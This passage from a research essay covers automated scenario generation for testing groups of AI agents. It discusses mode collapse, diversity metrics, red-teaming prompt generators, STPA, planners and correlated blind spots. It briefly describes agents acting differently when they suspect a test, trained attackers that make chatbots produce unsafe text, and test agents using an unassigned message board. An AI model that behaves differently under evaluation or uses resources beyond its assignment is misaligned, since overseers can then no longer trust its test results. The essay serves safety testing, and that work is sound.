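One agent's doubt could then affect the whole result. If each of the 20 purchasing agents has an independent 5% chance of suspecting a test, at least one will do so in 64% of runs. Suppose nine buyers would normally repeat both their orders when confirmations are late. Duplicates then make up 31% of all orders, and the market fails. If one of the nine grows suspicious and waits, the share falls to 29% and the market still fails. If that buyer tells the other eight and they all wait too, there are no duplicates and the run passes. Conformity could also have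 the opposite effect, if a doubtful agent carries on because everyone else treats the market as real.

A tester could measure how much a single agent's voiced suspicion changes the group's behaviour. In half of the runs, one buyer would send the others a message saying that the market looks like a test. In the other half, the buyer would send a neutral message of the same length. The tester would then compare repeated orders between the two halves.

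The realism win rate is harder to adapt because it requires real logs of agent groups for comparison. A tester who has these logs should show the judge only what one agent saw. A judge that reads the whole log might reject a run because two messages contradict each other, even if no agent received both.

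## Measuring how varied a scenario set is

A generator can write the same realistic scenario over and over. *SimpleStrat* reports an example of this problem, called mode collapse, in which a language model asked to play rock paper scissors chose rock 99 times out of 100. If 80 of 100 scenarios for the invented market are about late confirmations, the tester uses up to 104,000 model calls on one idea. Measuring variety before the runs takes less computation, but the measures that need no runs are also the easiest to score well on without real variety.

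### Why models repeat themselves

Base models give more varied answers than the assistants developers make from them, so most explanations of mode collapse focus on post-training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of it to the people who rate answers for preference training. Psychologists have found that people like text that is familiar and easy to read. If raters share this typicality bias, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is roughly

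r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p₀(y | x),

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, p₀ is its probability under the base model and α is the strength of the bias. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Answers with a higher probability under the base model tended to get higher marks for helpfulness, and α came out at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model.

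Preference training also penalises departures from the base model, with weight β. Among equally useful answers, the trained model's probabilities are then proportional to the base model's probabilities p₀ raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Because γ is greater than 1, common answers become more common. Suppose a base model writes about late confirmations in 50% of its market scenarios, fraud in 30% and wrong prices in 20%, and raters find all three equally useful. With γ = 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%.

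However, typicality bias in preference data is probably not the main cause. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also measured the variety of poems at successive stages of training for one model, Tulu 3, scoring variety as 100% minus the average similarity between poems. The score was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training. About 70% of the drop came before preference training.

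*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* also attributes the problem to alignment training in general. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* gives a different kind of explanation, in which the model's internal states become confined to a small region as it writes. Both could be true, since training might make the region small.

### Repetition within and across models

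For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real chatbot users. They asked more than 70 models 100 of these questions, 50 times each, and turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

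Among the 25 models described in detail, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as close, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a social media page. Adding a second generator may therefore bring less variety than a tester expects.

Jiang and colleagues used answers to different questions as a baseline, and these had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to one question share a topic and a format. They used the same data to compare answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question. The median similarity was still 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61% of all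 pairs of answers to the same question. The answers are repetitive, but a similarity of 0.8 does not show that two of them contain the same idea.

Newer models don't seem to produce more varied output. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for metaphors about 12 topics, and the average similarity among answers from the same model was 0.805. Of 750 metaphors about time, 80.5% compared it to a river. The OpenAI models tested were no newer than GPT-4.1, and the test predates the strongest models of late 2026. It is unclear how varied human answers would be. The researchers tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

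In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) counted distinct answers instead of averaging similarities. They gave 20 models 1,100 prompts that have many good answers, and ran each prompt ten times per model. Two answers count as different if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A small classifier, trained on 1,000 pairs the researchers labelled by hand, judged whether answers were different. Its accuracy on new pairs was 79% according to the main text and 71% according to the appendix, so small differences between models mean little.

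| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Combined score for variety and quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

These models date from 2024. Within a family, the smallest models were usually the most varied. Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the prompts. Although they all worked or studied at one institution, their answers were more varied than those of most models.

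### Word overlap and embeddings

Measuring word overlap, as BLEU did in the MASK experiments, is the simplest way to look for repetition in a set of scenarios. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tried BLEU and similar measures and found that the results often differed from people's judgments about which answers were equivalent. Two scenarios can describe the same problem with almost no words in common, as in "Confirmations arrive ten steps late" and "nobody hears back from the payment desk until next week". They can also use the same words to describe different problems, as in "The supplier bills the buyer" and "the buyer bills the supplier".

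Embeddings handle paraphrases better, but an average similarity doesn't show how the scenarios are distributed. An average of 0.8 can come from a hundred mild variations on one idea, or from one dominant idea and a few very different ones. A tester would want to keep the rare ideas in the second set, but couldn't tell from the average that they exist.

Embeddings also mix the subject of a text with its method. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to write prompts that make a chatbot misbehave. Some of its prompts aimed at different kinds of harm but all used the template of a satirical opinion piece. The researchers therefore removed the part of each embedding that represented the prompt's goal and compared only the rest. A tester of the invented market could similarly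 remove the part that represents the goods, so that a shortage of paper and a shortage of toner count as nearly the same scenario.

### The Vendi score

*The Vendi Score* (2022) turns a table of similarities into an effective number of different items. The table K gives the similarity of every pair among n scenarios, with 1 for each scenario compared with itself. Dividing K by n gives a normalised table whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like shares of the set. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

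VS = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

It is 1 when all the scenarios are identical and n when no two have anything in common.

Suppose a generator writes 100 scenarios, of which 90 are identical and the other ten are each unlike all the rest. The normalised table has one eigenvalue of 0.90, ten of 0.01 and 89 of zero. The entropy is

−0.90 log 0.90 − 10 × 0.01 log 0.01 ≈ 0.095 + 0.461 = 0.555,

and the exponential of 0.555 is about 1.74. The set contains 11 stories but has a score of 1.74, because rare stories have little weight.

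That low score fairly describes a repetitive generator, but it understates the variety a tester can get from the output, because deleting 89 of the 90 copies leaves 11 scenarios with a score of 11. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the score to a family of measures that give rare items more or less weight. For the full set, the measure at one extreme counts all 11 stories equally and gives 11, while the one at the other extreme depends only on the share of the most common story and gives 1.11. The drawback of counting all stories equally is that, with real embeddings, a copy with one changed word would count as a new story.

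The choice of similarity measure matters just as much. If 100 scenarios contained 100 different ideas and every pair had a similarity of 0.7, which Schaeffer and colleagues found to be typical, the Vendi score would be only about 7.2, so a score of 7 does not mean that a set contains seven stories. Scores are useful for comparing two generators if the tester uses the same embedding model and the same number of scenarios for both. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) reports that the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of items, which is a problem for very large sets but not for a few hundred scenarios.

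### Categories and causes

Sorting scenarios into a taxonomy gives results that are easier to read. The tester can see that a set contains 60 technical faults and no changed rules, and can ask for what is missing. But the count depends on the labelling method. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label what each metaphor compared time to, the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, but 132 of the answers gave several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave only one, the effective number was 1.86. A generator that puts five problems in every scenario could inflate its count in the same way.

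Scenarios can also fill every category and still share one causal structure, as the 12 versions of an uncertain order in the market's archive did. One way to detect this is to compare what the scenarios change in the simulator rather than their descriptions. Suppose a generator proposes a strike at the payment company, a clerk's holiday and a software fault. If each scenario's code delays every confirmation by eight steps starting at step 12, and the purchasing agents receive the same messages, all three are the same test.

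Two scenarios with the same delay but different reasons for it become different tests if the agents learn the reason. A buyer that has read about a strike may wait, while one that has heard nothing may order again. So the comparison should cover both the simulator's settings and every message the agents receive. A program can compare the settings exactly, but it may count two messages with the same meaning as different because they are worded differently.

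### Distinct failures in the target agents

A tester wants scenarios that expose many different weaknesses, so the most direct measure of variety is the number of distinct failures they cause in the target agents. The tester can adapt the rule from *NoveltyBench* and count two failures as the same if one repair would fix both. Suppose one generator makes the market fail in 40 of 100 runs, always because buyers repeat their orders. Another causes only 12 failures, but these include repeated orders, unpaid bills and stock that a supplier promised twice. The second generator has a lower failure rate but reveals more problems to repair.

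This measure needs up to 130,000 model calls for 100 scenarios, and its result depends on the agents as much as on the scenarios. A robust market would give a count of zero for even the most varied set, though the same set might expose weaknesses in a later version of the market. Any mistakes the judge makes also affect the count. It therefore makes sense to screen scenarios with the other measures first and count failures among those that remain.

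### Why nonsense looks varied

All the measures that compare texts reward nonsense, because it is unlike everything else. If 50 of 100 scenarios are copies of one story and the other 50 are random strings with nothing in common, the Vendi score is about 14, although the set contains only one usable scenario. *NoveltyBench* shows a milder form of this problem in real models. Llama 3.2 1B gave more than twice as many distinct answers as GPT-4o but scored lower on variety and quality combined, because many of its answers were poor.

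A search that rewards variety will find ways to raise its diversity score without producing more useful scenarios. Beutel and colleagues noticed that their attacking model could easily do this by adding arbitrary text, so they penalised long prompts. *Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) builds the quality of each item into the score.

For simulations, it is simpler to remove invalid scenarios before measuring variety. In the market, runs with the careful and reckless scripted agents can identify many invalid scenarios, but scenarios that work through persuasion need a separate check. The tester should then compare sets with equal numbers of valid scenarios, because a larger set will usually contain more distinct ones whatever its source.

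### Asking for several scenarios at once

*Verbalized Sampling* increases variety by changing the prompt. The tester asks for five scenarios in a single reply, each with its probability, instead of requesting one at a time. The prompt can also require every probability to be below 10%. In creative writing, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. After preference training, the Tulu model's poems had a variety of about 30% with this method, compared with 10.8% for single requests.

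Some of this gain comes from asking for a list. When human raters scored the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests got 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and a list with probabilities 3.01. For stories, the plain list barely raised the score, from 2.74 to 2.76, but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), adding probabilities lowered coverage when GPT-4o produced up to 50 answers to simple questions. A plain request for all the answers reached 90% coverage, the same request with probabilities reached 84%, and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 69%. A tester should therefore try a plain list as well.

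Asking a model for a list of answers requires no training and few extra calls, but it can lower quality. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that quality fell when they asked for too many answers at once, and that the basic version of their prompt lowered it more for small models than for large ones. The stated probabilities also can't replace operating records, because they may reflect how often things appear in text. When Claude Sonnet 4 named US states, for example, its probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

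Asking the model to be original is even easier, but the effect may be superficial. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five such prompts, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased the spread of the embeddings, and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to at most 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance.

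Zhang, Diddee and colleagues had more success when they kept the earlier answers in the prompt and asked for a different one. Three leading models of the time then gave answers about as varied as the eight researchers' answers. But the requests have to run one after another, with a longer prompt each time. *Inducing Sustained Creativity and Diversity in Large Language Models* warns that methods designed to vary a small set of answers start to repeat themselves in long searches.

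### Choosing the goals before the details

Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI first had a language model list many different goals for an attack, each with a criterion for success. They then trained a second model to write prompts that achieved these goals, and in some versions rewarded it for differing from its earlier attempts. The table gives results for attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe text. Higher figures for variety mean the prompts were less similar.

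| Method | Overall variety | Variety of style | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with a goal, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Training for success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Training with assigned goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Assigned goals and a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The success rate was 17 percentage points lower with the extra variety than with training for success alone. Achieving that variety also required reinforcement learning, and the results differed considerably between training runs.

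A more serious problem is that the attacker's goals had little influence on its attempts. It achieved its assigned goal in only 15% of attempts with the simpler training and 3% with the versions that rewarded differences from earlier attempts. Most of its successes were unsafe answers of some other kind. If a tester of the invented market starts from a list of 50 ways for bills to go unpaid, a program should check that each run tests the intended one.

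### Filling a grid of risks and tool paths

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to agents that use tools, without training the model that writes the initial tests. For each agent and category of risk, such as leaking private data, GPT-5 listed six specific outcomes and then wrote five tests for each. Every new test had to differ from the earlier ones for that outcome, either in the sequence of tools the agent was likely to use or in whether the danger came from the agent's surroundings.

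On average, 28.4 of the 30 tests for one agent and category had different paths. The average was 15.6 when GPT-5 wrote each test directly and independently. Listing outcomes first raised it only to 18.3, so most of the improvement came from showing the model its earlier tests. The drawback is again that the model has to write the tests for each outcome in sequence.

Set size also explains most of SIRAJ's lead over Agent-SafetyBench, an existing collection. SIRAJ had 1,920 tests and averaged 28.4 different paths per agent and category, while Agent-SafetyBench had 429 tests and averaged 5.8. When Zhou and colleagues randomly cut their set to 429 tests, its average fell to 6.6.

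These figures count the paths the generator predicted, not the ones the agents took. In a check of successful attacks, the agent followed the whole predicted path 63.5% of the time. A tester who has already run the scenarios should count the actual paths instead.

SIRAJ covers only single agents, and a grid for a group of agents would be much larger. In the invented market, combining the 512 possible sequences of three messages between roles with six kinds of failure would give 3,072 cells, and running each cell once could take about four million model calls in total. Some cells would be impossible to fill, such as an unpaid bill in a sequence where no supplier sends a bill, and a program could remove many of these before any agent runs.

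## Whether models prefer familiar failure stories

A grid of risks contains only the kinds of failure someone listed, and a language model often writes the list. When a tester asks a model how an agent ecosystem might collapse, its answers may lean towards events that make good stories, such as a rogue agent, a hacker or a market crash. The list may therefore leave out duller problems, such as stale data and ambiguous instructions, even if they cause more of the real failures.

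Let g(c) be the share of generated scenarios in which cause c starts the failure, and f(c) its share among real failures of similar systems. The familiar-story hypothesis predicts that g(c)/f(c) is above 1 for vivid causes and below 1 for dull ones. People who have not seen the generated scenarios should rate how vivid each cause is, because a researcher who has seen them could call a cause vivid just because models overproduce it.

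This bias is different from mode collapse. A generator that writes 80 of 100 scenarios about late confirmations is repetitive, but it doesn't show this bias, because late confirmations are a dull cause. For a tester, the shortage of dull causes matters more than the excess of dramatic ones. Extra scenarios about hackers may be worthwhile because a rare attack can do great damage, but a cause missing from the set never gets tested. If only 1% of a generator's scenarios involve stale prices, a set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none.

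There is reason to expect models to prefer familiar failure stories. In the ROGUE-AI collection, 62 of the 72 incidents of real harm involved no attacker. Wang and colleagues found that the most common causes were acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and taking a high-impact action without a confirmation or limit (21). By contrast, 76 of the 89 attacks that researchers had demonstrated were prompt injections. A model that learned about agent failures mainly from security research would probably write too much about attackers. But direct evidence that models do this is scarce, and the closest studies examine other kinds of output.

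### Harms that models left out

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment*, compared the AI harms that models predict with those in the news. They collected 91,930 articles from 266 news sites in 30 countries and used GPT-3.5 to extract harms and neutral descriptions of the technologies from these. They then gave 514 of the descriptions to four models, which each wrote one harm per description. Two of the models, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, were instruction-tuned. The other two were versions of GPT-3 and Mistral-7B that the researchers had fine-tuned on about 32,000 other examples from the same articles.

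The table shows how often eight of the study's ten categories of harm appeared.

| Category | News | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Fine-tuned GPT-3 | Fine-tuned Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal impacts, such as disinformation | 42.0% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 36.0% | 41.8% |
| Privacy | 16.5% | 23.7% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 9.9% |
| Economic impacts, such as job losses | 9.9% | 24.5% | 33.5% | 8.9% | 13.9% |
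| Accuracy and reliability | 7.2% | 9.3% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| AI governance | 7.2% | 0.8% | 0% | 9.1% | 6.4% |
| Security | 2.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| AI-generated content | 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Autonomous system safety | 1.2% | 0% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The fine-tuned models covered all ten categories. GPT-4 missed two categories, AI-generated content (such as the difficulty of recognising fake images) and autonomous system safety (such as self-driving car crashes). Mistral-7B-Instruct missed AI-generated content and AI governance, which includes weak regulation and decisions nobody can explain.

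These gaps only partly fit the hypothesis. Both instruction-tuned models underrepresented governance, which is a dull subject, but GPT-4 also left out car crashes, which are vivid. Both models mentioned unreliable output about as often as the news did. The most clearly overrepresented harms were economic ones such as job losses, which are familiar but not especially dramatic.

A category may also be missing because the models could name only one harm per description. A self-driving car can crash or put drivers out of work, for example, but a model limited to one harm has to omit the other. Asking for ten harms per description would show whether the category is still missing. The categories also describe harms rather than causes, so the study can't show which causes models tend to give. A leaked customer list is a privacy harm whether a hacker stole it or an employee set the wrong permissions.

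News coverage is also selective, as Allaham and Diakopoulos acknowledge. Outlets in ten countries published 84% of the articles, and the ten categories did not include people's loss of agency, a harm researchers often discuss. The fine-tuned models also had an advantage because their training examples came from the same articles as the test. The study therefore shows that instruction-tuned models miss some of what the news covers, but not that the news is closer to reality.

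Reviewing scenarios one at a time would not reveal such gaps. The researchers rated 99% of the harms GPT-4 generated as very plausible, a higher share than for either fine-tuned model.

### Fiction with little conflict

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, found few dramatic plots in fiction by GPT-4o mini, which suggests that models don't prefer such plots in general. They had the model write 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries, with a prompt that specified only the nationality and a length of 1,500 words.

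Most of the stories had the same plot. In a typical American one, a woman returns from the city to her home town, where a developer wants to demolish the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers its spirit and she decides to stay. Stories from other countries added local symbols such as fjords or olive trees, but they also played down real conflicts and ended in reconciliation.

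Other studies of fiction also suggest that models favor positive relationships and predictable endings. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) found that characters in models' science fiction had more positive relationships than those in human stories. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) measured narrative tension by how hard it is for a model to predict a story's ending. Stories by leading models had the lowest tension of any collection tested, yet model judges rated them above professional fiction. However, a survey, *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), also cites work in which GPT-4's stories matched highly rated human ones for emotional engagement.

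These results suggest that models' plots are more sanitised than dramatic, which fits the models' difficulty with playing subtle villains. However, Rettberg and Wigers did not ask for a disaster, and asking for a market collapse rules out most happy small-town stories. Scripts for war games or company crisis exercises would be a better comparison than fiction, because their writers also want something to go wrong.

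A generator could write a scenario with a dramatic cause and a tidy ending. In the invented market, a hacker might falsify prices, and the buyers might then notice, warn each other and restore order by step 50. Such a scenario prescribes the behaviour that the simulation is supposed to test. A tester can prevent this by asking only for the starting situation and outside events, so that the target agents' reactions come from the simulation.

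### Memorable events and probability judgements

People often judge how common an event is by how easily they can recall examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This leads people to overestimate how often rare but memorable events happen. If models had a similar bias, it might explain a preference for familiar failures.

A review, *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* (2024), lists GPT-3.5 as showing the availability heuristic. The experiment behind this, in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), tested whether the model relied on easily accessible information when it had more relevant information. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes another test, which adds a recent example of an outcome to the prompt and measures how much the model's probability estimate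 changes. Both tests concern information in the prompt, but the familiar-story hypothesis is about what a model produces from its training.

The benchmark *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) mentions vivid and recent events in its description of one family of biases, but scores that family by whether a model's choice depends on the order of the options. Choices depended on the order in 30% to 66% of cases for the three models tested. Instructions intended to reduce this bias made almost no difference, so adding "avoid dramatic scenarios" to a prompt may not work either.

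*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) proposed that a model may solve a more common problem than the one in the prompt. In one example, the prompt called for code that adds some numbers and squares the total, but Codex wrote code that squares each number before adding them. A scenario generator might similarly turn a request about a stale price feed into a story about a hacked one. A tester could detect this by requesting specific dull causes and counting how often the scenarios contain them.

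Failures in generated agent tests provide some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generated scenarios automatically and analysed 170 runs in which agents behaved unsafely. It attributed 40 of them (24%) to pressure from an attacker, 48 to poor reasoning about who had authority, 29 to misread context and 26 to a failure to consider consequences. But these categories describe why the agents failed, so they do not show how many scenarios contained an attacker, and the 170 runs exclude those in which the agents resisted one.

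### How to test the hypothesis

A direct test would compare the causes in generated scenarios with those in an incident catalogue. For each recorded incident, a researcher would describe the system as it was beforehand, without mentioning the cause, and ask the generator for ten ways the system could fail. The systems should match because scenarios about banks will have different causes from incidents involving coding agents. The incidents should also be more recent than the generator's training data, so that it cannot recall them.

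The researcher would then rewrite all the descriptions in the same format and at a similar length, so that people could label the causes without knowing which descriptions came from the catalogue. They would need to label every contributing cause. Wang and colleagues recorded only the cause closest to the agent's decision, so they counted deleting the wrong database as a wrong target even if the instruction had been unclear. That rule would hide many of the ambiguous instructions that the hypothesis is about.

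Suppose 60 of 100 generated scenarios involve an attacker, compared with 10 of the 72 incidents that caused harm in actual use. A simple measure of the bias is the ratio of the odds:

(60/40) / (10/62) = 9.3.

The catalogue is biased towards newsworthy events. If incidents with an attacker are r times as likely to be recorded as those without, the corrected ratio is 9.3r. With r = 3 it would be about 28, so ignoring this bias would understate the generator's preference for attackers. But companies may hide attacks or fail to notice them, which would make r less than 1. The difference would disappear only if r were about one-ninth.

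The choice of records matters even more. Of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues considered for replication, 109 involved an attacker, because this larger set includes researchers' demonstrations. Against this baseline, the same 60 scenarios give a ratio of only 1.2, and the apparent bias almost disappears. A fair test should therefore use incidents that caused real harm, and separate those known only through the news from those that a company has described itself. Internal fault reports would be better still, because engineers record many dull problems that never become public.

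To help explain the result, engineers could list possible failures of the same systems, which would show whether the model's bias is stronger than theirs. The model could also estimate how common each cause is. If its estimates are accurate but hackers still appear too often in its scenarios, the problem lies in how it chooses stories, and assigning causes in advance might fix it.

A researcher could do this now for single agents, but probably not for agent ecosystems. *The CASE Framework* (2026) classified 62 agent incidents and placed only seven in the category that includes failures of coordination between agents. If one of seven incidents involved an attacker, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 51%. Larger collections do not necessarily help. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) screened 3,754 records from two public repositories and kept 695, but it covers only failures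 between agents and people.

### Going through every control action

Testers can look for dull causes systematically without waiting for this evidence. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, treats accidents as failures of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that these failures can occur while every component works properly.

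Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages of STPA. The analyst first lists unacceptable losses and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, the analyst maps who or what controls each process, including the commands sent and the feedback returned. For every command, or control action, the analyst then considers four possibilities: it does not happen, it happens but causes harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these.

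Applied to three control actions in the invented market, the third stage might produce this table:

| Control action | Does not happen | Happens but causes harm | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent confirms a payment | Buyer assumes the order was lost | Confirmation names the wrong order | Confirmation arrives ten steps late | Not applicable |
| Supplier updates a price | Buyers keep seeing the old price | New price is per sheet, but buyers read it as per box | Price changes after buyers have ordered | An expired discount stays visible |
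| Payment agent blocks a supplier | Double bills continue to be paid | An honest supplier loses its payments | The block starts after the second bill is paid | The block continues after the dispute ends |

None of the 11 entries requires a hacker, and stale data is among them without anyone having to think of it. The analyst could turn each entry into a scenario and leave the wording to a language model.

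Language models can also help with the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) used a similar checklist and found models effective at working through it, with people reviewing the results. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model for hazard analysis, and found hazards including an unlogged model call and a report emailed before its errors were resolved. Mylius also cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

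The results depend on what the map includes. OpenAI's test agents found a message board that nobody had assigned them, and an analyst whose map omitted the board would not have asked what they might do with it. A market is also harder to map than a factory because suppliers and buyers influence each other without either being in charge. The preference for familiar failure stories could also return in the last stage. A model may suggest a hacker as the cause when asked why a confirmation is late, so the prompt should request several ordinary causes for each entry.

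### Enumerating futures with a planner

STPA examines control actions one by one, but serious failures often require several events in sequence. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) generates such sequences with a planner, a program that searches for chains of actions in a formal model. The analyst specifies the starting situation, the possible events, when each can happen and what it changes. The analyst also chooses the "drivers", the uncertain outcomes that distinguish one future from another.

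Polyscene returns one story for each combination of driver values that it can reach within a fixed number of events. Each story must change something the organisation cares about and end differently from what the organisation expects. Each action must serve the interests of whoever takes it, respond to someone else's action, or prepare for a later action that does either. The planner does not rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage in the search. This follows from the design, not from an experiment. The analyst's choice of events can still favour familiar ones.

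In a simplified version of oil company Shell's planning before the 1973 embargo, the two drivers are whether the producers stay united and whether the region is at war. With at most three events per story, Polyscene finds two stories. In one, war breaks out, an importing country supplies its ally and the producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers split and the importer's economy grows. Polyscene excludes united producers at peace because Shell already expected that outcome. It doesn't find divided producers at war because that story takes more than three events.

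#### Wars among six countries

The first case study started from the situation on 1 January 2021 and covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The model had 65 types of action and 15 drivers, one for each pair of countries, showing whether the two were at war. With up to five events, Polyscene found eight outcomes, and five of the pairs were at war in at least one story.

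Three of those pairs had fought by 1 January 2026: Russia–Ukraine, Iran–Israel and Iran–United States. The other two, Iran–Ukraine and Russia–United States, had not, and neither had any of the ten pairs that Polyscene left at peace. Five pairs chosen at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time, but random choice is a weak baseline because these rivalries were already well known. Abdelwahed and colleagues also built the model after the wars, so hindsight may have influenced it.

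The stories were less accurate than the outcomes. In the story that ends in war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asks Iran for support, although the starting situation lists Iran as hostile to Ukraine. In the simplest story about Iran and the United States, Iran attacks first, but in June 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites before Iran fired at an American base. Polyscene also missed the overlap between the war in Ukraine and the other two wars. The Russia–Ukraine and Iran–United States wars appeared together only when the limit rose to seven events.

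#### Disrupted shipping routes

The second case study covered the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. Its drivers were whether the route closed, whether ships diverted and whether a manufacturer stopped a production line. Polyscene found three outcomes for each route. Of these, one occurred at Suez, one at Panama, one at Baltimore and none at Hormuz. This count excludes the *Ever Given*'s blockage of Suez in March 2021, which was also among the outcomes, because the researchers had used it to set their thresholds.

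Some correct outcomes had the wrong cause. At Panama, a drought led one shipping line to move cargo by rail. In Polyscene's story, a blockage sent ships around South America. The model had no railway but did include low water. Polyscene returns only one story per outcome, so it could return a blockage in place of a drought that led to the same result. A tester who wants varied causes should therefore make the cause one of the drivers.

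Polyscene also missed the factory stoppages of January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin halted production in Europe because ships were avoiding the Red Sea. In the model, a stoppage requires a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. Raising the limit to seven added no new outcomes for Suez. Polyscene is biased towards short stories rather than familiar ones, and dull failures often build up slowly.

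This would be a serious problem in the invented market. One delay followed by seven buyers repeating both their orders is 15 events. The tester could treat "seven buyers repeat their orders" as a single event, but then the person writing the model would have to think of the group failure first. It is safer to take the outside events from STPA, use the planner to combine two or three of them, and run the real agents to see how they react. Comparing these scenarios with an equal number from a plain request that includes the same incident records would show whether the extra work brings in more of the dull causes.

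## Blind spots shared by generator, agents and judge

The main danger is a blind spot that the generator, the agents and the judge all share. For example, all three might treat a duplicate bill as a new one. A generator that seldom produces scenarios with stale prices does little harm if the purchasing agents check prices anyway.

### How correlation changes the odds

Suppose the generator misses 30% of hazards and the target agents mishandle 30%. If these errors are independent, both happen for 9% of hazards. More generally, if both errors have probability p and their correlation is ρ,

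P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that the generator misses a hazard and the agents mishandle it is 0.09 + 0.105, or 19.5%. The generator then misses 65% of the hazards that the agents mishandle, which are the ones a tester most needs to find, compared with 30% if the failures were uncorrelated.

With a judge that also overlooks 30% of failures, the calculation needs another assumption, because the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all three err. Suppose that for half of all hazards, related models either all err or are all correct, and that for the other half they err independently. Each pair then has a correlation of 0.5, and all three err on 16% of hazards, compared with 2.7% if their errors were independent. The table shows how many of the hazards that the agents mishandle would be detected.

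| Generator | Judge | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the agents | Related to the agents | 24.5% |
| Unrelated | Related to the agents | 24.5% |
| Related to the agents | Unrelated | 24.5% |
| Unrelated | Unrelated | 49% |
| Related to the agents | Program that never errs | 35% |
| Unrelated | Program that never errs | 70% |

Replacing only the generator or only the judge with an equally good unrelated model does not help here, because the remaining related model still has every shared blind spot. Real errors are less all-or-nothing, so replacing either model would probably help a little.

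### How similar models' errors are

The 60% agreement on wrong answers mentioned earlier comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It was measured among 71 models answering questions with four options, where chance would give 33%. Among 349 models answering questions that mostly had ten options, agreement was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

After allowing for accuracy and other factors, models from the same developer agreed on their errors only 2.2 percentage points more often in the smaller group and 6.6 points more often in the larger one. Accuracy mattered more. In the smaller group, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors 13.5 points more often. A tester who picks the best model from each of two developers may therefore gain little independence.

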